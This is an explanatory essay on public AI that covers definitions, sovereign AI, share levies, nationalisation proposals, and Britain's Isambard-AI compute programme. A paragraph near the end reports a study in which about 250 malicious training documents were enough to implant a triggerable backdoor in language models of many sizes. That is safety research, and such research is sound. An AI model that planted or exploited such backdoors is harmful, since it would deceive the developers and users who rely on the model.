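# Public AI: Publicly Provided AI Infrastructure for Broad Access and Institutional Defence

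## What is public AI?

Public AI is AI infrastructure or services that governments, or other bodies accountable to the public, provide or govern for a stated public purpose. Japan runs a computing system that researchers and businesses can use. Researchers at Swiss public institutions have built a language model called Apertus. Projects like these are the exception, because a few companies train most of the strongest AI systems and sell access to them. Supporters of public AI want public institutions to supply part of what those companies supply now, though they disagree about which part and why.

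The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public AI, traces the term to "Build AI by the People, for the People", a 2023 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders.

### One request through the AI stack

Suppose a doctor at a clinic has ten minutes to review a forty-page patient record. The doctor uploads the record to a program and asks for a one-page summary. The program sends the text to an AI model, which consists largely of learned numbers, often billions of them, called weights. Chips in a data centre use the weights and the text to produce the summary a few letters at a time, and the program displays it.

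The AI stack is the set of layers that such a request depends on. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a survey from Vanderbilt University, lists four: hardware, cloud computing, models together with their data, and applications. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the organisation Open Future, treats computing power, data and models as the core and puts applications on top. The parts are much the same, and a public body can act on each.

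The application is the program the doctor sees. A health service could write it, buy it, or set conditions for any product that handles patient records.

The application runs on a model. A public body can train one from scratch, as the Swiss did, adapt a model that someone else has released by training it further on medical text, or pay a company for access. Only a body that trains from scratch can decide everything the model learns from.

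That decision has practical consequences at the data layer. Models learn from large amounts of text, and governments hold a lot of it. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, offers census information and agency reports for training, and the British government has proposed a National Data Library. A public body can also govern data without releasing any. For example, a health ministry that publishes no patient records can still decide who may train a model on them and on what terms.

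Compute means the specialised chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) and the data centres that house them. A government can build a data centre, rent capacity in one, or subsidise other people's use. Programmes usually allocate compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. According to Sieker and colleagues, Nvidia holds an overwhelming share of the chip market, so even a government that owns its supercomputer usually buys the chips from a private supplier.

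AI models need compute for both training and inference. Training is the long and expensive process that sets the weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, and it costs money every time a doctor uses the model. Sieker and colleagues cite an estimate that running ChatGPT in 2023 cost up to $700,000 a day. They also point out that public supercomputers have to serve many kinds of science and are generally not available for inference. A country could therefore train an excellent model but lack the compute to run it for the clinic.

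Who holds a model's weights also matters. The owner of a proprietary model keeps the weights and sells access, so the patient record usually travels to machines that the owner or a cloud partner controls. The owner can change the price or terms, and can apply safeguards such as refusing harmful requests, verifying users' identities, monitoring use and cutting users off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a health service could run one in its own data centre. Anyone can also alter the model, including to remove its safeguards. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can check what went into it and, with enough compute, repeat the training.

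DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, is open-weight. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is fully open. Most frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at a given time, are proprietary. The term "open-source" causes a good deal of confusion because it has competing definitions. Sieker and colleagues reserve it for fully open models.

### What makes a model public

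*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) judges whether a model is public by the institution around it, because the same model with the same weights may be public, private or open-source. Its early definition of public AI covers publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Schneier made a similar point in a passage that appears in *im not afraid of ai im afraid of ai companies* (2023). He excluded corporate models that people may use for free, corporate models that the government has licensed, and open-source models whose builders are not politically accountable to the public.

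Schneier (2024), in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, describes public AI as a public option, a publicly provided service that competes with private ones without replacing them. He compares it to American proposals for a government health plan that people could choose over private insurance. Federally funded models would set a baseline for price, quality and ethical practice, and companies would have to match it or lose business.

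The Public AI Network's definition requires that everyone can use the system free or at cost, that the public has ultimate control over it, and that its funding keeps it a public good permanently. Because of the last requirement, a model that a ministry trained and opened to everyone, then sold to a company two years later, would not qualify, even though it would meet most of the other definitions on the day of release.

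*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) adds regulation to the definition. It uses "public AI" to mean both layers of the AI stack that the public sector provides, owns and operates, and utility-style regulation of private AI companies to protect competition and prevent abuses of power. *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, adopts that wording and includes non-profit organisations among the providers. The 2025 survey by Sitaraman and Parek uses a narrower definition, which leaves out regulation and open-source projects without government backing.

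Sieker and colleagues require transparent governance, public accountability, open and equitable access to components such as data and models, and a clearly defined public function. They treat publicness as a matter of degree, on a scale of six levels:

1. Free components from companies, such as PyTorch, the toolkit for building AI that Meta released.
2. Commercial platforms that serve public goals, such as Hugging Face Hub, where developers share models.
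3. State-funded computing infrastructure.
4. Components made as public goods, such as Mozilla's Common Voice speech dataset.
5. Fully open systems that rely on commercial compute, such as OLMo.
6. Systems with public data, models and compute, such as Spain's Alia.

What counts as public AI depends on the definition. PyTorch is on the bottom level of this scale, but Sitaraman and Parek would exclude it because no government directs it. Yet their survey includes India's computing programme, in which private companies keep ownership of the chips. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) is broader still, combining public funding, access and accountability with commitments from private companies on openness and safety.

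A deeper disagreement is whether public AI should compete with commercial systems. *Public AI: Policies for democratic and sustainable AI infrastructures*, an article on OECD.AI, sets out the white paper's argument and adds that public AI policy should aim to reduce dependence on commercial systems and generate public value, not to compete with them. (The article carries its authors' views, not the OECD's.) Advocates of a public option think it works only by competing, because a service that nobody would switch to puts no pressure on companies.

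The two camps are closer in practice than this suggests, since the same article argues for public models as near as possible to the frontier. But the difference affects how to judge a model like Apertus. Nathan E. Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but praise its transparency and copyright compliance. Such a model might be good enough to free a Swiss hospital from a foreign supplier for some tasks, but it looks weak as a competitor that would force OpenAI to behave better. Vincent and colleagues warned in 2023 that public AI has to be at least competitive with private options or risk irrelevance.

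### Regulation, sovereignty and shares

Public provision gives people a service, while regulation limits what the owners of existing services may do. A rule could oblige a cloud company to serve every clinic on equal terms, but the company would still own the machines. Vincent and colleagues argue that officials who build and run AI gain experience that they cannot get from regulating at a distance. But a government can adopt either policy alone, and running a service brings costs and legal liabilities that a regulator avoids.

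Sovereign AI is AI that a state can keep using without the permission of a foreign company or government. It can be entirely private. In April 2026, for example, Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British AI companies, as Hajdari reports in *Public ownership of AI*. Such a fund can reduce a country's reliance on foreign suppliers while leaving every model under corporate control. Nathan Sanders and Schneier complain that big technology companies often use the term to market their products to governments, and Sieker and colleagues note that Nvidia promotes it strongly. This commercial interest does not make the worry about foreign dependence false, since a hospital that relies on a foreign AI service has a problem if that service disappears.

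Public shareholding, by contrast, makes the state a part-owner of private AI companies. The most ambitious example is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a 50 percent levy on the stock of large AI companies, payable in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the Treasury, which would give the public half the company and halve each existing owner's portion. Later share issues would trigger a further levy to keep the public stake from falling.

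The levy would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from the AI business. The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists drawn up in Congress, and the commission would vote the shares and choose representatives for the companies' boards. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value. Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates the fund at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), which would make the yearly payout about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

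None of this would give the clinic a service. The state would gain votes and income while the companies went on running the models. Nathan Sanders and Schneier, writing ten days before the bill appeared, also objected to the plan because a government that owns AI shares has a reason to want AI companies to grow, and so to be lenient with them. They cite Norway, where in their view the state's dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. The bill would partly address this by letting the public's board representatives put goals such as worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. But the payout would still depend on the market value of the shares, so the incentive would remain. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather use taxes to share the wealth and a public option to influence the technology.

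The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and quotes David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, calling the plan "straight up confiscation of property". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a much smaller version. Leading AI companies would give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* a stake.

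### Nine governments, four approaches

Real programmes rarely fit one definition neatly. Sitaraman and Parek studied the European Union and eight countries (Britain, Canada, China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) and sorted the projects into four approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | The government contracts with companies or subsidises them | IndiaAI; the US research resource pilot, which relies mostly on company donations | Dependence on suppliers, and little expertise inside government |
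| Networked collaboration | The state funds universities, research institutes and non-profits | Canada's AI institutes; New York's Empire AI | Hard to reach the scale of private companies |
| State-corporate fusion | The state invests in companies and steers them | China; the United Arab Emirates | Hard to tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public options | The government creates and runs the resource itself | Japan's ABCI computing system; the Emirati Falcon language model | Needs large, sustained spending and skilled staff |

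Governments mix these approaches, sometimes within a single layer of the stack, which is why the Emirates appear twice. Public provision is also hard to distinguish from public shareholding when the state and companies are fused. The Chinese state, for example, owns stakes in AI firms, and Sitaraman and Parek count the resulting projects as public AI even though a company may run them.

Under outsourced provision, the clinic's request would still run on a company's hardware, with the government paying some or all of the bill. Under a public option, a public agency would run the service and need staff who could fix it. Outsourcing is faster because the state buys what already exists, but Sitaraman and Parek argue that it leaves officials knowing less about the technology, and so less able to judge what suppliers sell them.

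They lean towards public options and research networks, which they expect to build more public expertise and spread the economic gains more widely. This is plausible, but they support it mainly with general arguments about government contracting and market power. They had few results to measure when they wrote in May 2025. ABCI was small compared with private infrastructure, and they described Falcon as still at an early stage.

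## Why would governments provide AI that companies already sell?

A government that wants its hospitals and universities to use AI can buy AI services like any other customer instead of building its own, or give a university a voucher to spend with a cloud company. It can also regulate how AI companies behave, and use antitrust law to restrain or break up a company that abuses its market power. These tools usually cost the state less than a public data centre or a public model, so advocates of public provision have to show why the tools would not be enough. They make four main arguments, each of which depends on different facts.

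### Users and purposes that the market leaves out

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute and sell it to customers who can pay. Advocates of public AI conclude that the state should provide for valuable users who cannot pay and for valuable purposes that have no paying customer.

The premises are well supported. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 percent of AI compute. In *There's something else we should be worrying about*, New York Times columnist Ezra Klein points out that Goldman Sachs can afford vast amounts of compute, while public universities cannot. His example of a neglected purpose is curing rare diseases, which cause great suffering but often affect too few people for a cure to be profitable.

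Klein's column, first published on 31 May 2026, tentatively suggests that the public should directly control one or more frontier models. It does not discuss who would build such a model or what it would cost. The rest of the agenda does not require a public model. The government would buy compute and make it affordable for universities and public agencies. It would fund new datasets and clean up its existing ones. It would also guarantee a market for solutions to public problems, as Operation Warp Speed did in 2020 when it promised to buy Covid vaccines that companies were still testing. A company that found a treatment for a rare disease would have a guaranteed buyer.

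Much of public AI is procurement and subsidy. If a university lacks only money, the government can give it a voucher for computing and does not need to own any chips. Public ownership is better if owning machines costs less than renting them, or if users need something that companies will not sell, such as access to a leading model's training data. A chip shortage is a less clear reason for public ownership. Vouchers would push up prices when supply is short, but a government that builds its own data centre has to compete for the same chips. It would secure capacity for its own researchers and leave less for everyone else.

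Some supporters of free markets think it is cheaper for governments to own computing infrastructure than to rent it. In early 2024, Dean Ball, a policy writer who identifies as a classical liberal and often argues against AI regulation, argued for a publicly owned research cloud. Stanford University then had several hundred of Nvidia's latest chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. Ball welcomed the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which subsidises American researchers' use of commercial clouds, but he expected renting to cost significantly more than owning in the long run. A federal task force had estimated that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

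Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, had criticised the same $2.6 billion plan from the other side because they thought it would mostly serve big technology companies and do nothing for public ownership. So support for public compute crosses political lines, but Ball is proposing research infrastructure, not a state-run rival to ChatGPT.

### Independence from suppliers

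In September 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal argued that the American government needs AI that it owns and runs. They reasoned that armies, intelligence agencies and emergency services will rely more and more on AI, that only a few companies can supply the best of it, and that those companies' interests may conflict with the state's. They were responding partly to technology executives who said that the United States should rely on its leading companies, and avoid restraining them, to stay ahead of China.

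Sitaraman and Pascal's main example is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. Musk acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld the service to prevent a Ukrainian attack, and they ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a major war. They also describe the more ordinary problem of lock-in. A government with only one supplier cannot switch to another, so the supplier can raise prices and demand concessions.

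Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and previously worked on government supercomputers, critiques the Vanderbilt paper almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024). He asks when a major technology company has ever withheld a critical product from the US government over politics. He cannot picture a successful company doing so, because the damage to its business would outlast any president it disliked. Starlink is only a partial counterexample, since Musk withheld service from Ukraine, not from the US government.

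Lockwood's reasoning works better for Washington than for smaller customers. An American AI company would hesitate to cut off the Pentagon, but losing a Swiss hospital would barely affect its business. The US government can also regulate its suppliers. Sitaraman and Pascal themselves propose nondiscrimination rules, which would require chip makers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms. Switzerland has much less power to impose such rules on a company in California. The independence argument is therefore stronger for countries without leading AI companies than for the United States, the country Sitaraman and Pascal had in mind.

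Even there, a government has cheaper options than training its own model. It can sign contracts with several suppliers, or keep an open-weight model running on machines it controls. A fully public system is worth the extra money only if there is a real chance that all the suppliers will fail or refuse at the same time, and if the public system is good enough to replace them when that happens.

A public system also depends on government funding. Lockwood asks what happens to a government data centre when Congress cannot pass a budget and the government shuts down. During one shutdown, he kept his salary only because he worked for a contractor that continued to pay him. He argues that a private owner would not let a building full of expensive chips sit idle for weeks.

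### A baseline for price and conduct

A public option is meant to put pressure on companies, which would help even people who never use the public option. Sitaraman and Pascal extend the idea to systems that only the government uses. They argue that if an agency could do a job in-house, contractors would have to offer better prices and deliver on time.

This works only if companies can overcharge. Lockwood doubts that they can, and describes AI as one of the most competitive technology races private industry has ever seen. Schneier and Sanders (2026), two of the leading advocates of a public option, have since supplied evidence for his view. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they write that the best models are "basically commodities" and that open-source and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind the leaders. If so, private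 competition already keeps model prices down, and a public model would add little. A public cloud might do more, because ownership of compute is far more concentrated.

Companies that sell cheap models can still hide what they trained them on. In their 2023 essay, Schneier and Sanders reject the idea that the government could simply license or buy models from big technology companies, because a buyer would not see or control how the models were trained. But a buyer as large as the US government could try to require that visibility and control in its contracts, and a disclosure law would apply to every company, including those whose customers do not care how models are trained. A public model trained on properly licensed data seems most useful here as a demonstration, which legislatures can cite when companies claim that nobody can build a useful model that way.

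Sitaraman and Pascal also propose structural separation, which bars the owner of essential infrastructure from selling services that depend on it. American law once stopped railways from owning coal companies, because a railway with its own coal could overcharge rival mines for transport. A similar rule could separate cloud companies from model developers. Lockwood asks whether antitrust law already covers this kind of discrimination against rivals, and warns that AI companies could move to countries with lighter rules. If separation worked, it would weaken the case for a public option, because a fairer private market would leave less for a public competitor to correct.

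### Research that markets underfund

Companies underinvest in work whose benefits go mostly to people who do not pay them. Klein's example is the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that the US National Science Foundation began funding in the 1970s. Decades later Google DeepMind used it to build AlphaFold, the model behind part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Sitaraman and Pascal add that technology companies have spent billions of dollars on choosing which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits.

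Lockwood replies that companies have their own reasons to fight hunger and disease, because both are bad for business. This reply is weak because a company that paid to end a famine would bear the whole cost, while every other company shared the gain. Each would therefore do better to let another pay.

But a good reason to spend public money does not by itself justify building a public model. In Klein's own example, the public paid for the data and a private company built the model. Grants, prizes and public datasets can support a lot of neglected research on rented machines. Public infrastructure becomes necessary when researchers cannot rent what they need to do the work.

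Research on AI safety may be such a case. Ball worried that leading companies had stopped publishing much of what they learn, so university researchers often spend time on ideas the companies have already tried. Sitaraman and Pascal think the government needs its own computing and staff so that public employees and independent researchers can build and test frontier models. Lockwood considers this unworkable because the government would have to compete directly with the world's largest AI companies. Lockwood would rather see the government build trust with them. A law could instead give outside researchers access to private models, which would probably be the cheapest option.

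Sitaraman and Pascal go further and argue that public servants in a closed, classified facility should be the first to handle a dangerously capable system. They think companies have an incentive to release products too early, and that the government has a good record of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. Lockwood answers that the AI companies guard their secrets just as closely, and that the government's record cannot be compared with a private one, because companies are not allowed to do that work. The proposal would also require a public laboratory to develop such a system before any company did. None of the other arguments requires so much of a public programme, and the usual worry is that public models fall behind.

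### Could a government do it well?

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market think tank Competitive Enterprise Institute, replied to Klein a week later in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He expects a government model to be obsolete before it is finished. He argues that the government would have to bid for scarce chips and engineers against some of the richest companies in history. Legislators would fight over where to put the data centres, and would add conditions, such as union labour or American-made equipment, that raise costs and cause delays. He also expects each administration to shape the model's values. He thinks the government should use AI but not develop its own, just as it should not build its own mobile phone.

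Private data centres face local politics too, and Klein notes that some jurisdictions have banned them. Nighohossian grants that governments are good at collecting and distributing data, which fits Klein's plan for public datasets. The point about chips and engineers is harder to answer, because a public programme pays market prices for both.

Both sides use Healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013, as evidence. Nighohossian takes it to show that the government cannot build technology. Sitaraman and Pascal blame the habit of contracting out such work, which leaves agencies without staff who understand what they are buying. The case fits both accounts, since contractors built the site and officials managed them badly. We cannot tell from it whether a skilled public team would have done better.

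Lockwood thinks such a team would be very hard to assemble. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he replies that no such people exist in AI. He argues that an agency would have to pay some researchers more than the president earns to compete with industry. The two sides may have different jobs in mind, since Sitaraman and Pascal compare public employees with expensive consultants, while Lockwood compares them with researchers at OpenAI and Meta. An agency that adapts existing models or checks what suppliers offer could probably manage without researchers of that kind, but one that trains frontier models would need them.

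Lockwood's other main complaint is that the Vanderbilt paper ignores partnerships that already work. A contractor, UT-Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, and companies such as IBM and HPE have built supercomputers for the government. He calls arrangements like these the closest thing the United States has to a national AI infrastructure. Sitaraman and Pascal discuss public-private programmes, including a planned Department of Energy initiative with a budget request of $455 million, but find them too small and too reliant on private infrastructure. Lockwood's best examples are also public provision in the broad sense, since a national laboratory serves a public purpose with public money, so his objection is mainly to the government doing all the work itself.

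Advocates of public AI have replied to objections about cost and quality. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the internet as proof that the American government can build difficult technology when the need is urgent. Lockwood answers that the government led those projects because nobody could make money from them, whereas companies already profit from putting AI in their products. Schneier and Sanders conceded in 2023 that a public model might be worse than commercial ones and slower to improve, but thought broader access would be worth it. They wanted a smaller public role than Sitaraman and Pascal do, and saw no need for the state to own chip factories or cloud data centres. Leaving these to companies would save the government money, but a public model would then run on machines owned by the companies it was meant to keep in check.

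### Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic

A government could take over an existing laboratory instead of building one. In August 2026 Schneier and Sanders proposed that the United States nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them. They argue that the companies may never make lasting profits, because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months. The public would still miss the products and the scientists if the companies collapsed.

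They would split each company in two, without large payouts to executives or investors. The research side would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. The computing side would become a utility with local or regional owners and strict price rules. The new agencies would train on properly licensed data, take no money from advertisers, and stop repeating each other's expensive training runs.

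So far investors have not rejected Anthropic. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and its shares finished their first day 17 percent above the offer price. OpenAI looks weaker, though far from collapse. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) describes it as caught in a "down-round trap", a down round being a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last. But OpenAI was still seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026).

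If the condition were met, the plan's own premises would create problems. The government would take on the losses of a company that failed because its models cost more to run than customers would pay. And if free models are only months behind, the government would mainly acquire the staff. But Schneier and Sanders would put those staff on civil-service pay and let anyone dissatisfied leave, and many of the best researchers might do so if other companies were still hiring.

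In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes government ownership in every form, including partial stakes. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, which he thinks competition does better. He would address AI's risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

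Other supporters of nationalisation would not wait for a crash. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, a reason that applies equally to profitable companies. Nationalising before a crash would cost far more, however, because the US constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic's recent share sales valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

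## What has public computing power delivered so far?

Computing power is the layer of public AI with the longest record, because governments were buying supercomputers for weather forecasting and weapons research decades before anyone trained a large language model. Britain and the United States now give AI researchers free computing time on machines that few universities could afford, and Britain has paid consultants to evaluate its scheme.

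Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, define public compute loosely as any initiative that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing. They wrote the report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, after interviewing more than 20 policymakers and experts. They sort the initiatives into four families, according to how the computing reaches its users:

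- **General-purpose public machines.** The US Department of Energy's supercomputers serve many kinds of science, as do those of EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership. The risk is that money spread over several kinds of computing buys too little of each.
- **Public machines for AI.** These consist mainly of GPUs and suit AI research, including safety research. They can strengthen the monopoly of whoever sells the chips if the government does nothing else about the market.
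- **Networks of smaller data centres.** India's Open Cloud Compute project and China's city-owned data centres spread capacity across the country. Nobody has yet shown that this works with very large investments.
- **Vouchers and subsidies for commercial clouds.** IndiaAI uses these. The government does not have to build anything, but it may simply be subsidising the dominant companies, and it gains no independence from them.

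The British AI programme belongs in the second family, where Davies and Vipra put it. They put the American programme there too, but it is closer to outsourced provision, which is how Sitaraman and Parek classed it.

### How a researcher gets a GPU-hour

Britain's programme is called the AI Research Resource (AIRR), and its largest machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. The government paid £225 million for it, out of about £250 million for the programme's first stage, which also covered Dawn, a smaller machine at the University of Cambridge.

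The university settled the design in early 2024 and installed a small first phase, which a few researchers were using by the end of that year. Construction of the main site began in mid-2024, most of the chips were installed in early 2025, and the full system opened to users that August, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the machine with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* puts their value at about £25,000 each. That makes the chips worth about £136 million in total, or three-fifths of the budget.

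Researchers apply for time through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. The government guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes two small awards that are always open. First-time users and people testing their code can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and small companies developing a product can get up to 20,000. Both groups have three months to use their hours.

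Bigger projects have to compete for computing time. The government's 2026 *AI open access call* offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI for work in areas such as medical research and fusion energy. Each award could be 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, so there was enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Universities, companies and public bodies could apply, but the awards included no money, so winners had to pay their own staff.

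Free computing counts as a subsidy, so a company also has to put in some of its own money. If a small company's research project costs £100,000, including the value of the computing, the award can cover at most £70,000 and the company pays the rest. The limit falls to £45,000 if the project is closer to a finished product.

Each applicant scores up to five other applicants' proposals, and UKRI rejects the application of anyone who misses the deadline. It assigns proposals so that reviewers cannot improve their own chances by marking down a rival. It then sorts the applications into three tiers. Projects in the top tier get computing hours first, and a partial lottery decides which projects in the middle tier share what remains. UKRI and the government make the final decision. In the 2026 competition, the first projects could start 38 days after applications closed, which is fast for a public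 research award.

Some large awards arrive in stages. In an earlier competition, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, newcomers spent their first month on trial. They received the full award only after showing that their plan worked on the machine, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. This stops teams from tying up computing time they do not know how to use.

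From then on, the team draws down its award as it uses the machine. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith quickstart*, a manual for a newer AIRR machine, gives the example of an hour on four servers with eight chips each, which uses 32 GPU-hours. Chips reserved for a live session count against the award even if the user leaves them idle. Support staff help with problems by email. When the project ends, the team has a month to copy its files before the university deletes them.

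### Dividing up a year of Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs across the UK*. Its 5,448 chips could supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours in a year of nonstop use. An equal split would give each project about 47,700 GPU-hours, the same as five or six chips running all year.

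The real shares are far from equal. The project figures in this table come from the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, except the first, which is calculated from two days on eight chips. The last row is a commercial model, Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the frontier when Meta released it in July 2024. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours to train it on Nvidia H100 chips, which are similar enough to Isambard-AI's for a rough comparison.

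| Project | GPU-hours | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a weather model to map British air pollution | 384 | Less than 0.001% |
| Building over 600 financial forecasting models | 50,000 | 0.1% |
| Learning human movements from video | 180,000 | 0.4% |
| Training language models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages | More than 500,000 | 1% |
| Training a model of Alzheimer's disease (the company Prima Mente) | 1 million | 2% |
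| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | 65% |

Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 would have occupied all of Isambard-AI for almost eight months, and that model, from July 2024, is now old. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) estimates that the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months. If that pace has held since July 2024, a model of comparable standing today would need more than fifty times as much computing, or over thirty years of Isambard-AI. This estimate is rough because the leading companies rarely publish their figures, but no plausible correction would make a frontier training run feasible on the machine.

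Plenty of useful research needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, used Isambard-AI in a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team tested how many malicious documents an attacker would have to slip into a model's training data to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, whereas researchers had assumed that the number would grow in proportion to model size. None of the models had to be at the frontier, but the experiment required training many of them from scratch, which is hard to do with an ordinary university budget.

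The GPU-hours are also fairly cheap to supply. If Isambard-AI ran constantly for five years, its £225 million cost would come to about 94 pence per GPU-hour. At that rate, the largest award in the 2026 competition would be worth about £1.3 million. The true cost is higher, because no machine runs constantly and the £225 million may not cover all the electricity and staff. The centre that runs Isambard-AI has grown from no staff to about 35 in two years.

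### Did the British programme work?

The government hired the consultancy London Economics to evaluate AIRR under a £265,224 contract. According to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, a copy of the public notice, the consultants were to test whether AIRR had improved access to compute, and whether this had led to more science, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI.

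The first evaluation of the UK's AI Research Resource came out in November 2026 and covers the set-up and early operation of its two original machines. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the results. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of the users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said the resource had led to new innovations, products or services.

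The finding about speed is the most solid, because anyone can check the dates. About a year and a half passed between the final design of Isambard-AI and its opening to all users. The survey results are weaker evidence. People who receive something valuable for free will usually say it was worth applying for, and "new innovations, products or services" could mean anything from a piece of code to a medical test. A survey of users also cannot show what they would have done without AIRR. Some would have rented chips or used a university cluster, and others would have dropped the project. Comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out would give a better answer, and the lottery in the middle tier makes this unusually easy.

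Salmon also reports an estimated return of £6 for every £1 of public spending. The estimate comes from a companion report on Britain's AI compute investments in general, so it is not a measured return on AIRR. Isambard-AI had been fully open for only 15 months when the report appeared. Most economic benefits of research take longer than that to arrive, so the estimate probably depends heavily on forecasts.

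The evidence on whether Britain has enough public compute is mixed. London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users in the period it studied, although demand was approaching the limit as the Sovereign AI Fund began giving hours to start-ups. The University of Bristol reports that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. These findings can both be true, because a programme can turn applicants away while its existing users have all the computing time they need. The London Economics evaluation also probably covers a shorter period, since it counts 414 university projects and Bristol counts around 1,000 of all kinds. Oversubscription is weak evidence of need, because people ask for more of something when it is free.

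### How much computing does Britain need?

A second consultancy, Technopolis, tried to measure demand directly. According to Salmon, it estimates that Britain currently needs 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured on an H100 chip, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031.

These numbers are hard to believe. Supplying 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year would take 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running day and night. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public machine, could supply about 0.1 percent of that. Yet Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15 percent of British demand, which would take more than a hundred machines the size of Isambard-AI. The two estimates cannot both be right if they measure the same thing.

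The forecast for 2031 equals about 126 million H100s. Each can draw up to 700 watts, so together they could draw about 88 gigawatts, more than twice the United Kingdom's average electricity demand. Newer chips will do more work per watt, and British users can rent chips abroad, but the forecast still looks too uncertain to guide a building programme.

The survey behind Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI* is one likely source of error. It asked people how they get their computing and how much they expect to use, and Technopolis warns that the responses probably over-represent people who already use national facilities. That could explain the 15 percent, but not the billions of hours. The study is more useful on where people get their computing. Almost half of the users surveyed rely on local or private clusters, and companies make heavy use of commercial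 clouds. National facilities account for just under a third of academic use, so they matter a good deal to universities whatever the national total is.

The government has promised more than £1 billion to expand AIRR to twenty times its early 2025 size by 2030. Without expansion, AIRR would fall behind. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

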